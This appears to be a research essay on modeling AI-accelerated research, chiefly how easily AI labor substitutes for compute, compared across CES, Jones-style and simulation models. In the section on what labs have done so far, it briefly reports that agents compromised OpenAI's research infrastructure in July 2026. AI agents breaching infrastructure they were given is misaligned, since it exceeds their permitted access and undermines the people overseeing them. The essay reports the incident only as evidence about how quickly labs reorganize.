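Suppose unlimited labor would make research 20 times as fast (M = 20). If unlimited compute would make it 1,000 times as fast (N = 1,000), ρ is −0.15, almost exactly the AI Futures Project's median. Raising N to a million gives a ρ of −0.10, and even ten billion gives only −0.07. For ρ to be zero, which is the Cobb-Douglas case, both M and N have to be infinite. Kwa defends the claim that infinite compute could give infinite progress, but Cobb-Douglas also implies that unlimited researchers could make infinite progress on today's chips, which the compute sceptics deny. If Lifland's objection is right, ρ is below zero, but the objection doesn't establish how far below.

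Kwa also replies that the choice hardly matters, because the ratio of effective labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period the model covers. With α = 0.5, ten times the labor raises research effort 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.9-fold with ρ = −0.15, a difference that is small compared with the other uncertainties. METR's July note on researchers at Anthropic can therefore reasonably describe Cobb-Douglas as similar to what the AI Futures Project assumes. With a hundred times the labor, the gains are 10-fold and 6.8-fold, a difference that is harder to ignore. Kwa also intends the model to predict when AI will have automated nearly all AI research (the median is late 2032), not the takeoff that follows, when labor would grow much further.

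Someone who agrees with Kwa about compute and with the sceptics about labor can't use a CES function at all, since ρ controls both limits. The commenter who came up with the abacus suggests a lopsided model for this case, in which extra compute always helps but the gain from labor levels off. A simple version would be

Y = K^a · ML / (L + M − 1)

which equals 1 for today's lab, grows without limit as compute does, and levels off at M times the starting speed when only labor grows. The commenter sees one odd consequence: if labor and compute grow in step, additional labor eventually becomes worthless. Davidson finds that less strange, because very small experiments may stop being informative as frontier models grow, and there may be a limit to how well anyone can design the remaining ones.

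## Whether substitution gets easier as research is reorganized

Davidson argues in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks that a low ρ might apply only briefly. A lab that suddenly gained millions of AI researchers would not speed up much at first, because its research methods would still suit its old staff. Once the AIs had redesigned the work around scarce compute, ρ would rise to about 0 and the ceiling would disappear. The argument has four steps:

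1. In economic data, long-run estimates of σ are higher than short-run ones.
2. The reason is that, given time, people invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs.
3. Labs can redesign AI research in the same way, with smaller and better experiments and with kinds of research that need little compute.
4. Fast-thinking AIs could do this in days or weeks, where an economy takes years or decades.

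If all four steps are right, an observer might never see the low value. Each step has some support, but the later ones have less.

### How far apart the short run and the long run are

Economists find that σ is higher in the long run, but most of their long-run estimates are well below 1. In *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, Chirinko and Mallick (2014) filtered data on US industries to keep only cycles of eight years or longer, and estimated σ at 0.40. When they included faster fluctuations, the estimate fell to between 0.12 and 0.24. With α = 0.5, even the long-run value puts the ceiling at only 1.6.

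Chirinko (2008) surveys 75 years of research on the elasticity of substitution (σ) and concludes that the evidence favors a value between 0.40 and 0.60, with little support for Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). The result most favorable to Davidson comes from Balistreri, McDaniel and Wong (2002), who estimated σ for 28 industries covering the whole US economy and could not reject Cobb-Douglas in 20 of them. But they expected the true relationship to be close to Cobb-Douglas, and failing to reject it shows only that a σ of 1 is within the margin of error.

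It is also unclear whether to carry the gap over to AI research as a difference or as a ratio, and nothing in the data supports one method over the other. If σ is 0.7 in the first weeks of a takeoff, adding the difference that Chirinko and Mallick found (0.16 to 0.28) gives a long-run σ of 0.86 to 0.98, which still leaves a ceiling, though possibly an enormous one. Multiplying 0.7 by their ratio (1.7 to 3.3) gives 1.2 to 2.3, which removes the ceiling.

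A bigger problem is that much of the gap between short-run and long-run estimates may reflect how long firms take to change their stock of capital, with no new methods involved. Chirinko and Mallick treat σ as a single long-run number and argue that short-run estimates are biased downward by frictions that delay investment. Chirinko's survey describes some of these frictions: firms lose output while they break in new machines and retrain workers, and new capital takes time to build. In a software explosion the stock of chips is fixed by assumption, so that part of the adjustment never happens. The firms that León-Ledesma and Satchi studied, which pay to change their technology, are closer to what Davidson has in mind.

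### Jones's theory of production methods

Davidson takes the explanation for the gap from Jones (2003), *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*. Jones was trying to reconcile two findings. US growth has been steady for 125 years while equipment has become cheaper, which suggests a Cobb-Douglas production function, but most estimates of σ are below 1.

In Jones's theory, a production technique is an idea that works best with a particular amount of capital per worker. Adding workers without changing the technique helps less and less, as in a CES function with a negative ρ. Over time, people find techniques that suit the new ratio of capital to workers, and output follows a Cobb-Douglas function instead.

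The table applies Jones's function to a lab whose labor grows a thousandfold while its chips stay the same, with α = 0.5 and a short-run ρ of −0.4.

| Amount of labor that the lab's methods suit | Research effort |
|---|---|
| Today's | 4.9 |
| 10 times today's | 12.4 |
| 100 times today's | 24.5 |
| 1,000 times today's | 31.6 |

A partial redesign brings most of the benefit. A lab whose methods suit only a tenth of its actual labor still gets 77% of what it would get from perfectly adapted methods.

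Jones calls setting the long-run σ to exactly 1 "somewhat arbitrary" and then looks for conditions that would justify it. In the resulting model, research draws production techniques at random. Each technique uses capital and labor in fixed proportions, set by its output per worker and its output per unit of capital. Jones proves that if these two values come from independent Pareto distributions, the best techniques available for each mix of capital and labor trace out a Cobb-Douglas function as the number of draws grows.

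Under a Pareto distribution, a new record is equally likely to beat the old one by 5% however high the old one was. Jones notes that top incomes behave like this and heights do not, since nobody is ten feet tall. The model assumes that research ideas are more like incomes. Jones defends this assumption on the grounds that steady growth requires it, but a takeoff is by definition a departure from steady growth. The model also assumes that how well a technique uses labor is independent of how well it uses capital. If the two are correlated, the long-run production function need not be Cobb-Douglas.

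Jones proves that certain assumptions about ideas imply a long-run σ of 1, and proposes that those assumptions hold. The paper, which Jones labels preliminary, doesn't estimate either elasticity or measure how long adjustment takes. In its main simulation, the stock of techniques grows by about 10% a year for a century, regardless of economic conditions, and reaches roughly a million.

The theorem also depends on an endless supply of new techniques. If a lab knows only a finite number of them and its compute, K, is fixed, even unlimited labor can't raise its output above K times the output per unit of compute of the best known technique. Discovering more techniques raises this ceiling but doesn't remove it. In Jones's model, raising it m-fold takes about m^θ times as many techniques, where θ describes how quickly good ones become rare. At the illustrative θ values of 2 and 2.5 used in the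 simulations, a tenfold higher ceiling takes about 100 and 316 times as many techniques, respectively. On this account, a single reorganization at the start of a takeoff would not keep ρ near 0, and the AIs would have to keep inventing research methods very quickly.

Even if the theory is right for a whole economy, it may be wrong for a single field. In Jones's own data, capital's share of income fell from 41% to 22% in motor vehicles between 1960 and 1996 and rose from 25% to 42% in agriculture. It had a significant trend of at least a tenth of a percentage point a year in 22 of 35 industries. If every industry had a long-run σ of 1 and fixed weights on its inputs, these shares would be stable over long periods. Jones attributes the changes in shares to the short-run elasticity, but allows that changes in bargaining power could also explain them. If the short-run explanation is correct,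 some industries had still not finished adjusting after 36 years.

When capital is scarce in an economy, people can also buy more of the things that need little capital to make, such as haircuts. A research field lacks this option, because a lab that wants a better model can't produce something else instead.

### Redesigning research around scarce compute

Davidson would reply that AI research has plenty of options of its own. In a CES function, research stalls if either input stalls, but there may be several routes to superintelligence, and only one has to work. Some routes need little compute, such as building better software around a model (scaffolding) or having models generate training data for their successors. Davidson expects each route to have its own ρ, and expects labs to use the route with the most favorable ρ.

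In interviews that Forethought published in 2025, one researcher said that fine-tuning uses a small fraction of compute and is limited more by talent, so AI researchers could produce many more specialized models. Another described organizing AIs into a bureaucracy that does better work than any single model, then training the next model to imitate the bureaucracy's output.

An example shows how much this could matter. A lab puts 90% of its labor and compute into ordinary research, with ρ = −0.4, and 10% into a compute-light route, with ρ = 0. Both routes have α = 0.5, and labor on both then grows by the same factor. If progress on one route can replace progress on the other, total output is the sum of the two. If the lab needs both kinds of progress, the routes are complements, and the last column assumes an elasticity of 0.5 between them.

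| Labor | Either route will do | The lab needs both |
|---|---|---|
| × 1,000 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| × 1,000,000 | 105 | 6.2 |

When either route will do, the compute-light route starts small but ends up producing almost everything. Fitting a single CES function to the middle column would give a ρ of −0.27 at the first increase and −0.10 at the second, which would suggest that substitution had become easier even though neither route had changed. When the lab needs both routes, the compute-light one barely helps. Scaffolding and fine-tuning have to be applied to some underlying model, so the last column may be more accurate for progress over many years, though the middle one could hold for quite a while.

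The interviewed researchers also disagreed about how much waste there is to remove. One said that labs already use their chips very efficiently, particularly in large experiments. Small-scale experiments are also standard practice, so labs already do some of what the redesign proposes. Another researcher expected large gains from better organization, because communication in human companies is poor and employees work on things of doubtful value. But the same researcher thought most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which happen despite these problems.

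### Doing a neural network's arithmetic by hand

Davidson also supports a ρ near 0 with the example of infinitely many AIs doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, which the note tentatively credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

A CES function with a negative ρ implies that research is impossible without compute and that output has a ceiling however much labor there is. Both implications are false if labor can imitate compute at all, so the function can't be right in the absolute limit.

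But the AIs in a takeoff run on chips. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. If it needs ten tokens to multiply two numbers, it performs two trillion operations to do what a chip can do in one. A lab with a fixed number of chips would therefore always do better to run an experiment directly than to have AIs do the arithmetic. Even if software improved until the AIs wasted nothing, they could not perform more operations than the chips they run on. If half of a lab's research chips were running AIs, using those AIs to do the arithmetic could at most double its experiments, and the lab could get the same increase by running experiments on those chips instead.

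So the thinkers in the example would need their own hardware, which a software explosion rules out. The example also doesn't favor ρ = 0 in particular. If labor could substitute for compute at any constant rate, however low, output would eventually grow in proportion to labor, which is much faster than Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) allows.

### How fast a lab could reorganize

Davidson's "days or weeks" is a conjecture based on how fast AIs could think. The economic literature is little help, because Chirinko and Mallick chose eight years as the cutoff for the long run in their main estimate and did not measure how long firms take to adjust. As a rough guide, AIs that think 30 times as fast as people would do eight years of human thinking in about three months.

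AIs could make some changes within days and without new experiments, such as rereading every past experiment, setting stricter rules for stopping runs and rescheduling the cluster. Other changes require new experiments. For example, before a lab can rely on small runs to predict large ones, it has to do enough of both to learn when the predictions hold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that testing whether an algorithm scales well often takes a lot of compute.

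While the lab is reorganizing, its low short-run ρ also limits research into better research methods. Suppose today's lab would need two years to find those methods. With a short-run ρ of −0.4 and α = 0.5, unlimited labor speeds up the search at most 5.7-fold, cutting it to about four months. Finishing in two weeks would require a 52-fold speed-up. Davidson's timescale is therefore plausible only if the search needs unusually little compute, or if today's lab could have done it in a few months.

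Reorganization can still matter if it takes time, but it has to keep up with the growth of labor. If research labor doubled every month, as Emberson found for coding-agent use at OpenAI, and methods always lagged six months behind, the lab would be using methods designed for a 64th of its labor. In Jones's function, with the same short-run ρ, the lab would then produce 46% of what it would with up-to-date methods. That percentage stays the same as long as labor keeps doubling monthly, so output still grows as fast as under Cobb-Douglas. In an accelerating takeoff, labor doubles faster and faster, so a fixed six-month lag reduces output by a growing percentage.

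### What labs have done so far

There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 that labs can make substitution easier by reorganizing. A proper test would need a lab with plentiful AI labor and a fixed amount of compute, but leading labs have been adding compute quickly.

The closest thing to a test of how quickly a lab can reorganize its research came by accident at OpenAI. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, the company shut down the service it used to run training environments, then restored it with heavy restrictions. OpenAI reports that the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams changed how they worked. Less than three weeks later, in August, shifting compute away from the restricted Astra model took only about a week. This suggests that a lab can change its routines in weeks even with people in charge. But the July figures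 include a deliberate two-week pause, and the disruption came from a security problem, not a shortage of chips.

OpenAI's daily work has also changed to make use of abundant AI labor. Staff there report that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them to focus on other improvements. This saves people's time, but it is unknown whether it also produces more knowledge per unit of compute. People still set the research priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so the agents are not yet in a position to redesign the research themselves.

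According to Epoch AI, a shortage of compute pushes labs toward risky ideas that could save a great deal of it. Epoch mentions two innovations from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a more efficient method of reinforcement learning. This fits Jones's picture of people looking for techniques that suit the inputs they have. However, human researchers invented both methods, and both reduce the resources needed to train or run a model, which takeoff models already count as software efficiency. Counting them again as a rise in ρ would exaggerate the speed-up.

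Whether current AIs could find such methods at the frontier is also uncertain. METR (2026) considers it plausible, in a July note on measuring AI's acceleration of AI research, that agents can solve many textbook or toy problems but cannot improve highly optimized frontier algorithms.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, draws a pessimistic conclusion from METR's evaluation of Anthropic. By O'Shei's account, capabilities progress there doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, while staff informally reported a twelve-fold gain in productivity. O'Shei argues that new ideas still need time on the cluster, so faster engineers only increase demand for hardware. The gap between the two figures fits that explanation, but it would also arise if AI had sped up coding and left other work to people, or if staff had overestimated their gains. It therefore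 can't show whether Anthropic's research is becoming more or less dependent on compute.

### Why substitution could get harder

Parker Whitfill, co-author of the 2025 estimate for AI labs, has raised the opposite possibility, that σ falls over time. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill agreed with a commenter who doubted that σ would stay constant, and suggested that an explosion could run for a while and then fizzle once σ drops below 1. Whitfill gave this as an example and did not estimate how likely it is.

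A good reason to take it seriously is that labs will tend to use the easiest ways of saving compute first. For example, suppose that 90% of a lab's experiments fail. If AIs can recognize the failures and stop them after a tenth of the run, the lab can do 5.3 times as many experiments with the same compute. If they can do so after a hundredth, it can do 9.2 times as many. The limit is 10, because the successful experiments still have to finish. Better judgment about which experiments to start would raise that limit, but there would still be one if it takes some compute to learn whether an idea works.

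One of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected this pattern. The researcher thought that once labs had made the easiest advances, further algorithmic improvements would bring diminishing returns unless compute grew too. Methods that work only at large scale add to the problem. Another interviewee mentioned generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, as a technique that may fail in small runs and succeed in large ones. If such methods make up a growing share of the remaining discoveries as AI advances, researchers will learn less from small experiments.

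In Jones's terms, this would mean that output per unit of compute is more like height than income. If there is a fixed limit on how much a lab can learn from one operation, finding more techniques would bring the lab closer to that limit, and σ would fall below 1 as it approached.

If a lab has a thousand times its starting labor, fixed compute and α = 0.5, 1% more labor adds 0.91% to research effort when σ is 1.5, and 0.15% when σ is 0.8. With β at 0.3, progress is still accelerating when σ is 1.5 but slowing down when σ is 0.8. The switch from accelerating to slowing happens at a σ of about 0.89, so an explosion could continue for a time after σ fell below 1.

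Both could happen. Substitution could become easier in the first months, as AIs drop habits that made sense when researchers were scarce, and harder later, once they have used up the good ways of saving compute. The lab would still have the methods it had already found, so a model should let a later fall in σ reduce what additional labor contributes without reversing earlier gains.

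## Writing a changing elasticity into a model

Published models hold ρ constant within a run, so a modeler who expects substitution to get easier during a takeoff has to add that change. The simplest method takes one line of algebra, and the most elaborate simulates a lab running thousands of experiments. The methods differ mainly in how much of the change the modeler assumes rather than derives.

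### Letting ρ change with time

Davidson's shortcut, in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, is to use the long-run value from the start:

ρ(t) = ρ_long

This shortcut leaves only one number to choose, and it works if labs adapt their methods fast enough. In Jones's model of production methods, if research labor doubles every month, with a short-run ρ of −0.4 and an α of 0.5, a lab whose methods lag two weeks behind its labor produces 99% of what it would with up-to-date methods, so the shortcut introduces little error. With the six-month lag considered earlier, the lab produces only 46%, and the shortcut would be badly wrong.

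The modeler still has to choose ρ_long carefully. Davidson says that predictions for values between −0.2 and 0 don't differ significantly until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold seems too high. With α = 0.5 and fixed compute, a thousandfold increase in labor already multiplies research effort by 10 at −0.2 and by 32 at 0. A hundred-thousandfold increase multiplies it by 20 and 316, respectively.

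The next simplest method is a switch after a lag:

ρ(t) = ρ_short before date T, and ρ_long from then on

Trammell and Korinek describe a precedent from William Nordhaus, who assumes that AI exogenously raises the substitutability of capital and labor until ρ stays above zero. A switch in ρ is easy to check, because the model is an ordinary CES model before and after it. But labs don't replace all their methods at once, and the size of the resulting jump in research effort depends on how much labor has accumulated by then. If labor starts at 1 and doubles monthly, and ρ goes from −0.4 to 0, research effort jumps 2.2-fold when the switch comes after six months and 6.6-fold when it comes after ten.

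A smooth path spreads the change out:

ρ(t) = ρ_long + (ρ_short − ρ_long) · e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the time ρ takes to close 63% of the gap to its final value. If ρ starts at −0.4 and approaches 0, it reaches −0.15 after one τ and −0.05 after two.

The modeler must also decide what t measures, and this can matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose research at today's pace would take 26 weeks to close 63% of the gap. Suppose also that AIs come to supply 900 times the labor and think 30 times as fast as people, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

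| What t counts | Time to close 63% of the gap |
|---|---|
| Calendar time | 26 weeks |
| AI working time, at 30 times human speed | 6 days |
| Research effort, with α = 0.5 and ρ rising from −0.4 toward 0 | A little over 3 weeks |

Calendar time suits a redesign that depends on things AIs can't speed up, such as long training runs or approval from managers, while AI working time suits one that takes only thought. If the lab has to find its new methods by experiment, the clock should count research effort, which starts at only 4.8 times today's level because ρ is still low. Research effort increases as ρ rises, so the methods the lab has already found help it find the rest faster.

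### The normalization trap

Changing ρ in the middle of a run can abruptly change research effort, even if the lab has no new chips or workers. With K = 1, L = 1,000 and α = 0.5, moving ρ from −0.4 to −0.1 immediately raises research effort from 4.9 to 17.6.

The leap comes from the normalization point, or baseline, which in this example is today's lab. At any other ratio of labor to compute, a higher ρ gives more output from the same inputs. If the ratio is a thousandfold away from the baseline, raising ρ therefore increases output without adding labor or compute, as an invention would.

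Olivier de La Grandville introduced normalization in 1989 to prove that an economy grows faster when its inputs substitute more easily. His result compares economies that start from the same baseline and differ in σ, so a modeler can't use it to determine what should happen to a single lab whose σ changes over time.

The obvious repair is to move the baseline to the mix the lab has when ρ changes:

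Y = Y₀ · [(1−s)(K/K₀)^ρ + s(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K₀, L₀ and Y₀ are the values at that moment, and s is labor's share, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more labor. Re-anchoring removes the leap, but it also carries over labor's low share under the old ρ, which can be just as misleading.

The table compares several ways of modeling a lab that has a thousand times its original labor, the same chips and a ρ of −0.4. The last column shows research effort after labor grows another thousandfold.

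| Change to the model | Research effort at once | Labor's share | After another × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 6% | 5.6 |
| ρ rises to −0.1, baseline stays at the original lab | 17.6 | 33% | 109 |
| ρ rises to −0.1, baseline moves to the current lab | 4.9 | 6% | 6.6 |
| ρ stays at −0.4, methods now suit the current mix (Jones) | 31.6 | 50% | 154 |

With the original baseline, the lab learns to use its existing AIs better, so the modeler should expect a gain without new inputs. If the baseline moves, the lab uses its existing AIs as badly as before, and only AIs added later benefit from the new methods. It is hard to think of a reorganization that would work like that. In Jones's version, the lab redesigns its methods completely for the labor it has now, but the new methods will be just as rigid when labor grows again.

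The leap isn't always a mistake, but modelers should include it or leave it out deliberately. If they believe that labs will reorganize around abundant labor, research effort in their model should rise when that happens, and they should check whether a 3.6-fold rise is plausible and how long it would take. A modeler who sets K and L to 1 at the start of full automation, instead of at today's human lab, implicitly assumes that the lab already uses its first wave of AIs well.

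Re-anchoring can make Cobb-Douglas look like a tight bottleneck. Suppose ρ is −0.5 while labor grows a thousandfold, so that labor's share falls to about 3%. Then ρ rises to 0 and the baseline moves to the current mix. Another thousandfold increase in labor would raise research effort by only 24%, whereas a lab that had been Cobb-Douglas all along would gain 32-fold. With β = 0.3, software progress on fixed chips would keep slowing, because it accelerates only while labor's share is above β.

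The same thing happens on a smooth path if the modeler re-anchors at every time step. Each time labor grows by 1% relative to compute, the ratio of labor's share to compute's share changes by ρ%. At ρ = 0, labor's share stops falling but doesn't recover. With a ρ of 0.2, labor would have to grow another 30-million-fold relative to compute to bring its share from 3% back to 50%.

### An elasticity that depends on the mix

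Another approach makes σ depend on the lab's ratio of labor to compute instead of on time. Trammell and Korinek note that substitution between capital and labor may be easier when labor is the more abundant input, "or vice-versa," and may also change over time for unrelated reasons. They keep σ constant as a helpful starting point.

Economists have written down many such functions. *A Production Function with Variable Elasticity of Factor Substitution* (2019) traces the first to Liu and Hildebrand, who assumed a log-linear relation between output per worker, wages and capital per worker. One of the easiest to use is Nagesh Revankar's, from 1971. For a lab with constant returns, and leaving out a constant that sets the units, it reads

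Y = K^a · (L + abK)^(1−a)

σ = 1 + b · K/L

The modeler chooses a and b. Setting b to −0.3 makes σ equal to 0.7 when K and L are both 1, and setting a to 0.59 then gives compute a share of 50% today. As labor outgrows compute, σ rises toward 1. A thousandfold increase in labor raises research effort 18.6-fold, and effort has no ceiling as labor keeps growing. A CES function with a constant σ of 0.7 describes today's lab equally well, but under it the same increase in labor raises effort only 4.5-fold, and effort soon levels off.

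Revankar's function fits Davidson's argument well, perhaps too well. Once b is set, the modeler can't adjust how fast σ changes, and σ reaches 0.97 by the time labor has grown tenfold. Swapping K and L in both formulas instead makes substitution harder as labor grows. If b is then −0.001, σ falls from almost 1 to zero as labor rises a thousandfold, and research effort peaks at about 22 times its starting level. Beyond that point, extra labor reduces output in the formula, so the modeler must stop using it there.

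For more control, a modeler can turn to Growiec and Muck (2019), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, who generalize the normalized CES function so that σ changes by a fixed percentage for each 1% change in some other quantity. With the labor-to-compute ratio as that quantity,

σ = σ₀ · (L/K)^ψ

where σ₀ is today's elasticity and ψ sets how fast it changes. If σ₀ = 0.7 and ψ = 0.1, σ passes 1 when labor has grown 35-fold. Labor's share falls from 50% to 33% by then, and recovers to 45% by the time labor has grown a thousandfold. Research effort has by that point risen about 13-fold. Growiec and Muck also let σ vary with the inputs' shares, which would suit a story in which labs look hardest for ways to save compute once compute dominates their costs.

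None of these functions has the normalization problem, because research effort depends only on the current amounts of compute and labor. For the same reason, they leave out learning. If a lab's labor grows a thousandfold, substitution becomes easier immediately. If its compute later catches up, σ returns to its starting value, even though the lab would still know its new methods. These functions therefore suit methods that labs already know and will adopt once labor is cheap enough, but not methods that someone still has to invent.

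### A menu of techniques

A menu of techniques separates what a lab can do with one research method from what it can do by changing methods. Consider a lab with one unit of compute and two ways of doing research:

- **Large runs.** One unit of research takes one unit of compute and one of labor.
- **Small runs, carefully designed.** One unit of research takes a quarter of a unit of compute and four units of labor.

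Each of the two techniques needs compute and labor in a fixed ratio. Once a lab has enough labor for the compute it puts into a technique, more labor adds nothing, so σ is zero. The lab can also divide its compute and labor between the two techniques.

| Labor | Large runs only | Small runs only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

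With four units of labor, either technique alone yields a research effort of 1. If the lab puts 80% of its compute into large runs and 20% into small ones, each yields 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Between 1 and 16 units of labor, each extra unit adds 0.2 to research effort, although neither technique allows any substitution between compute and labor.

Once the lab has 16 units of labor, it can't substitute any more labor for compute, and research effort stays at 4 until somebody finds a technique that uses even less compute. If a new technique needs a sixteenth of a unit of compute and 16 units of labor for each unit of research effort, the ceiling rises to 16, which the lab reaches with 256 units of labor. At 1, 16 and 256 units of labor, research effort is 1, 4 and 16, exactly the square root of labor. Over a wide range of labor, a lab that keeps finding such techniques will appear to have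 a Cobb-Douglas function with α = 0.5.

In general, when a lab uses one technique at a time, its research effort is

Y = the largest value of min(b_i · K, a_i · L) among the known techniques

where a_i and b_i are technique i's output per unit of labor and per unit of compute. The modeler chooses where new techniques come from and how fast they arrive. With the independent Pareto draws that Jones uses, even the long-run compute weight is a result. It equals θ_K/(θ_K + θ_L), where each θ measures how quickly very good techniques become rare, θ_K for saving compute and θ_L for saving labor. When Jones drew 300 techniques with θ_K = 2 and θ_L = 4, the long-run function had a slope of 0.336, very close to the predicted one third.

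*A New Class of Production Functions* (Growiec, 2006) lets the two distributions depend on each other and gets a family of functions that includes both Cobb-Douglas and CES. León-Ledesma and Satchi report that Growiec later derived a long-run CES function from Weibull distributions, whose tails are thinner than Pareto's. A menu can therefore have a long-run σ below 1, so a modeler who wants Cobb-Douglas has to justify the distribution that produces it.

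Simulations that use a menu of randomly drawn techniques also tend to move in jumps. In Jones's simulation, capital accumulates, and its share falls while the economy uses one technique, then jumps up when the economy switches to another. Labor's share in an AI lab would move the same way.

A modeler can avoid the jumps by tracking only the mix of inputs that the lab's methods suit. This is Jones's short-run function, written for a lab:

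Y = [α(K/K\*)^ρ + (1−α)(L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) · (K\*)^α · (L\*)^(1−α)

K\* and L\* are the amounts of compute and labor that suit current methods. If compute is fixed, K\* is constant, and the modeler needs a rule for how L\* follows actual labor, L. A simple rule is that L\* grows at the rate ln(L/L\*)/τ, so it grows faster the further it is behind L. If labor doubles monthly and τ is two months, L\* settles at a quarter of L, and the lab produces 91% of what it would with perfect methods. This version needs only α, a short-run ρ and τ, and it makes the gain from reorganizing explicit. It is probably the most practical choice for someone who accepts Jones's theory, though it assumes that new methods never run out.

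León-Ledesma and Satchi replace the random menu with a smooth frontier, along which a firm can make its technology better at using one input only by making it worse at using the other. The shape of the frontier sets the long-run elasticity:

σ_long = σ_short + (1−σ_short)² / (1−σ_short−η)

Here η is the curvature of the frontier on a logarithmic scale. A straight frontier (η = 0) gives a σ_long of 1. If σ_short is 0.7, an η of −0.3 gives a σ_long of 0.85, and an η of 0.1 gives 1.15. The advantage of this method is that the modeler can choose any σ_long above σ_short. But choosing the curvature then amounts to choosing σ_long, and nobody has measured the curvature for AI research.

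All of these versions assume that a lab gets the full benefit of a better technique as soon as it adopts it. *Appropriate Technology and Growth*, the work by Basu and Weil on which Jones builds, argues that technologies are specific to particular combinations of inputs, so improving one technique needn't improve the others. Some of the tricks labs have accumulated for large runs may be useless for small ones. If so, a lab that changed methods would at first lose part of its lead, and a single measure of software efficiency can't show that loss.

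### Simulating the experiments

The most detailed method has no production function. *Pseudocode for the model* describes takeoff_modeling_v2, a simulation in which ten research teams stand in for a whole company and work through a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has its own times for design, programming, running and analysis, and its own expected gain in algorithmic efficiency, all drawn from lognormal distributions. When a team finishes a piece of work, the simulation takes these steps:

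1. If a run has finished, the team analyzes it, and algorithmic efficiency rises by that experiment's gain.
2. Otherwise, if all the team's current experiments are running and there are fewer than three of them, it picks a new one. A team with research taste T looks at T experiments at random and takes the one with the largest gain per week of staff work.
3. Higher effective compute then makes design, programming and analysis faster, on a schedule that the modeler sets by hand. It does not speed up the runs themselves, although better monitoring can shorten them.

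The model now calculates how well labor makes up for scarce experiments, instead of taking it as an input. Suppose a team can run three experiments at once, and each takes four weeks of staff work and three weeks to run. Staff time is the constraint, so the team starts an experiment about every four weeks. If AI makes the staff work a hundred times as fast, the limit of three simultaneous runs becomes the constraint, and the team can finish at most one experiment a week. Research is then four times as fast, and it can't speed up further unless the runs get shorter. If monitoring halves the average run time, the maximum doubles to two experiments a week.

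Taste is another way for thinking to replace experiments. Suppose the gain per week of staff work is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. The best of 10 experiments is then typically 4.5 times as good as the median one, the best of 100 is 12 times as good, and the best of 1,000 is 24 times as good. Each tenfold increase in taste helps by a smaller factor, and the best experiment in the whole pool would typically be only about 45 times as good as the median. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the best of 1,000 would be only 5 times as good. The value of superhuman taste therefore depends heavily on how much the gain varies between experiments, which labs could measure from their own records.

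The simulation, as written, is a poor guide to substitution between labor and compute. Each experiment has a running time but no compute requirement, and the limit of three experiments per team never rises, though the document notes that it probably should. Buying more chips therefore doesn't let a team run more experiments.

The simulated teams also keep choosing experiments as if staff time were scarce, because the ranking leaves out running time. Suppose two experiments are equally useful, but one needs a week of staff work and a six-week run, while the other needs four weeks of staff work and a one-week run. A human team might well prefer the first. Once AI does the staff work a hundred times as fast, the second is far better because it occupies a slot for a sixth of the time, but the simulated team still picks the first. It therefore doesn't make the kind of reorganization Davidson expects,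 a shift toward experiments that use more labor and less machine time. The document acknowledges that the ranking should ideally include running time.

Both problems look fixable. A modeler could give each experiment a compute cost, replace the three slots with a compute budget, and let teams rank experiments by the gain per unit of whichever resource is scarce. Running the simulation with different amounts of labor and compute would then show how σ changes with the mix. The simulation would still need distributions for all the times and gains, and its current constants are only roughly fitted to progress without automation. The method is appealing because experts can check its assumptions one at a time. A researcher who has no opinion about ρ may know quite well how long experiments take and how often they fail.

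### Easier substitution or cheaper experiments

Many of the changes that Davidson describes, such as stopping bad runs early, could go into a model as cheaper experiments while ρ stays fixed. If each unit of compute supports x times as many useful experiments, the CES function uses xK in place of K, and the ceiling becomes

ceiling = x · K · α^(1/ρ)

If each experiment needs a tenth of the compute, the ceiling rises tenfold. Raising ρ toward zero can lift the ceiling by any amount, and the ceiling disappears once ρ reaches zero. The table compares the two changes for a lab with K = 1 and α = 0.5, using today's lab as the baseline.

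| Change | Today's labor | Labor × 1,000 | Labor × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = −0.4) | 1 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Experiments 10 times cheaper, ρ = −0.4 | 2.4 | 39 | 55 | 57 |
| ρ rises to −0.1 | 1 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| ρ rises to 0 | 1 | 31.6 | 1,000 | None |

Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps more than even a change to Cobb-Douglas when labor grows a thousandfold, but much less when it grows a millionfold. A model that covers only the first few thousandfold growth in labor could therefore treat the redesign of research as a one-time drop in compute per experiment and keep ρ constant.

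The distinction becomes harder to see if experiments keep needing less compute. Suppose x grows with the square root of labor. The ceiling then keeps rising, and once labor is abundant, research effort also grows with the square root of labor, as it does under Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.5. Someone looking only at labor, chips and progress during a takeoff couldn't tell this apart from a ρ that had risen to zero.

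A modeler can use the column for today's labor to tell them apart in advance. If experiments needed a tenth as much compute, a present-day lab would be 2.4 times as fast with its current staff. Raising ρ would not speed up that lab, because ρ matters only when the mix of labor and compute differs from today's. So for any proposed improvement, the modeler can ask whether a lab with its current staff would benefit. A better rule for stopping failed runs would help right away, so it belongs in x. Having a thousand AIs study each experiment before it runs would not help a lab that doesn't have them, so it is a reason to raise ρ. An improvement already included in software efficiency belongs in neither x nor ρ.

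## Testing how much the predicted takeoff depends on the elasticity

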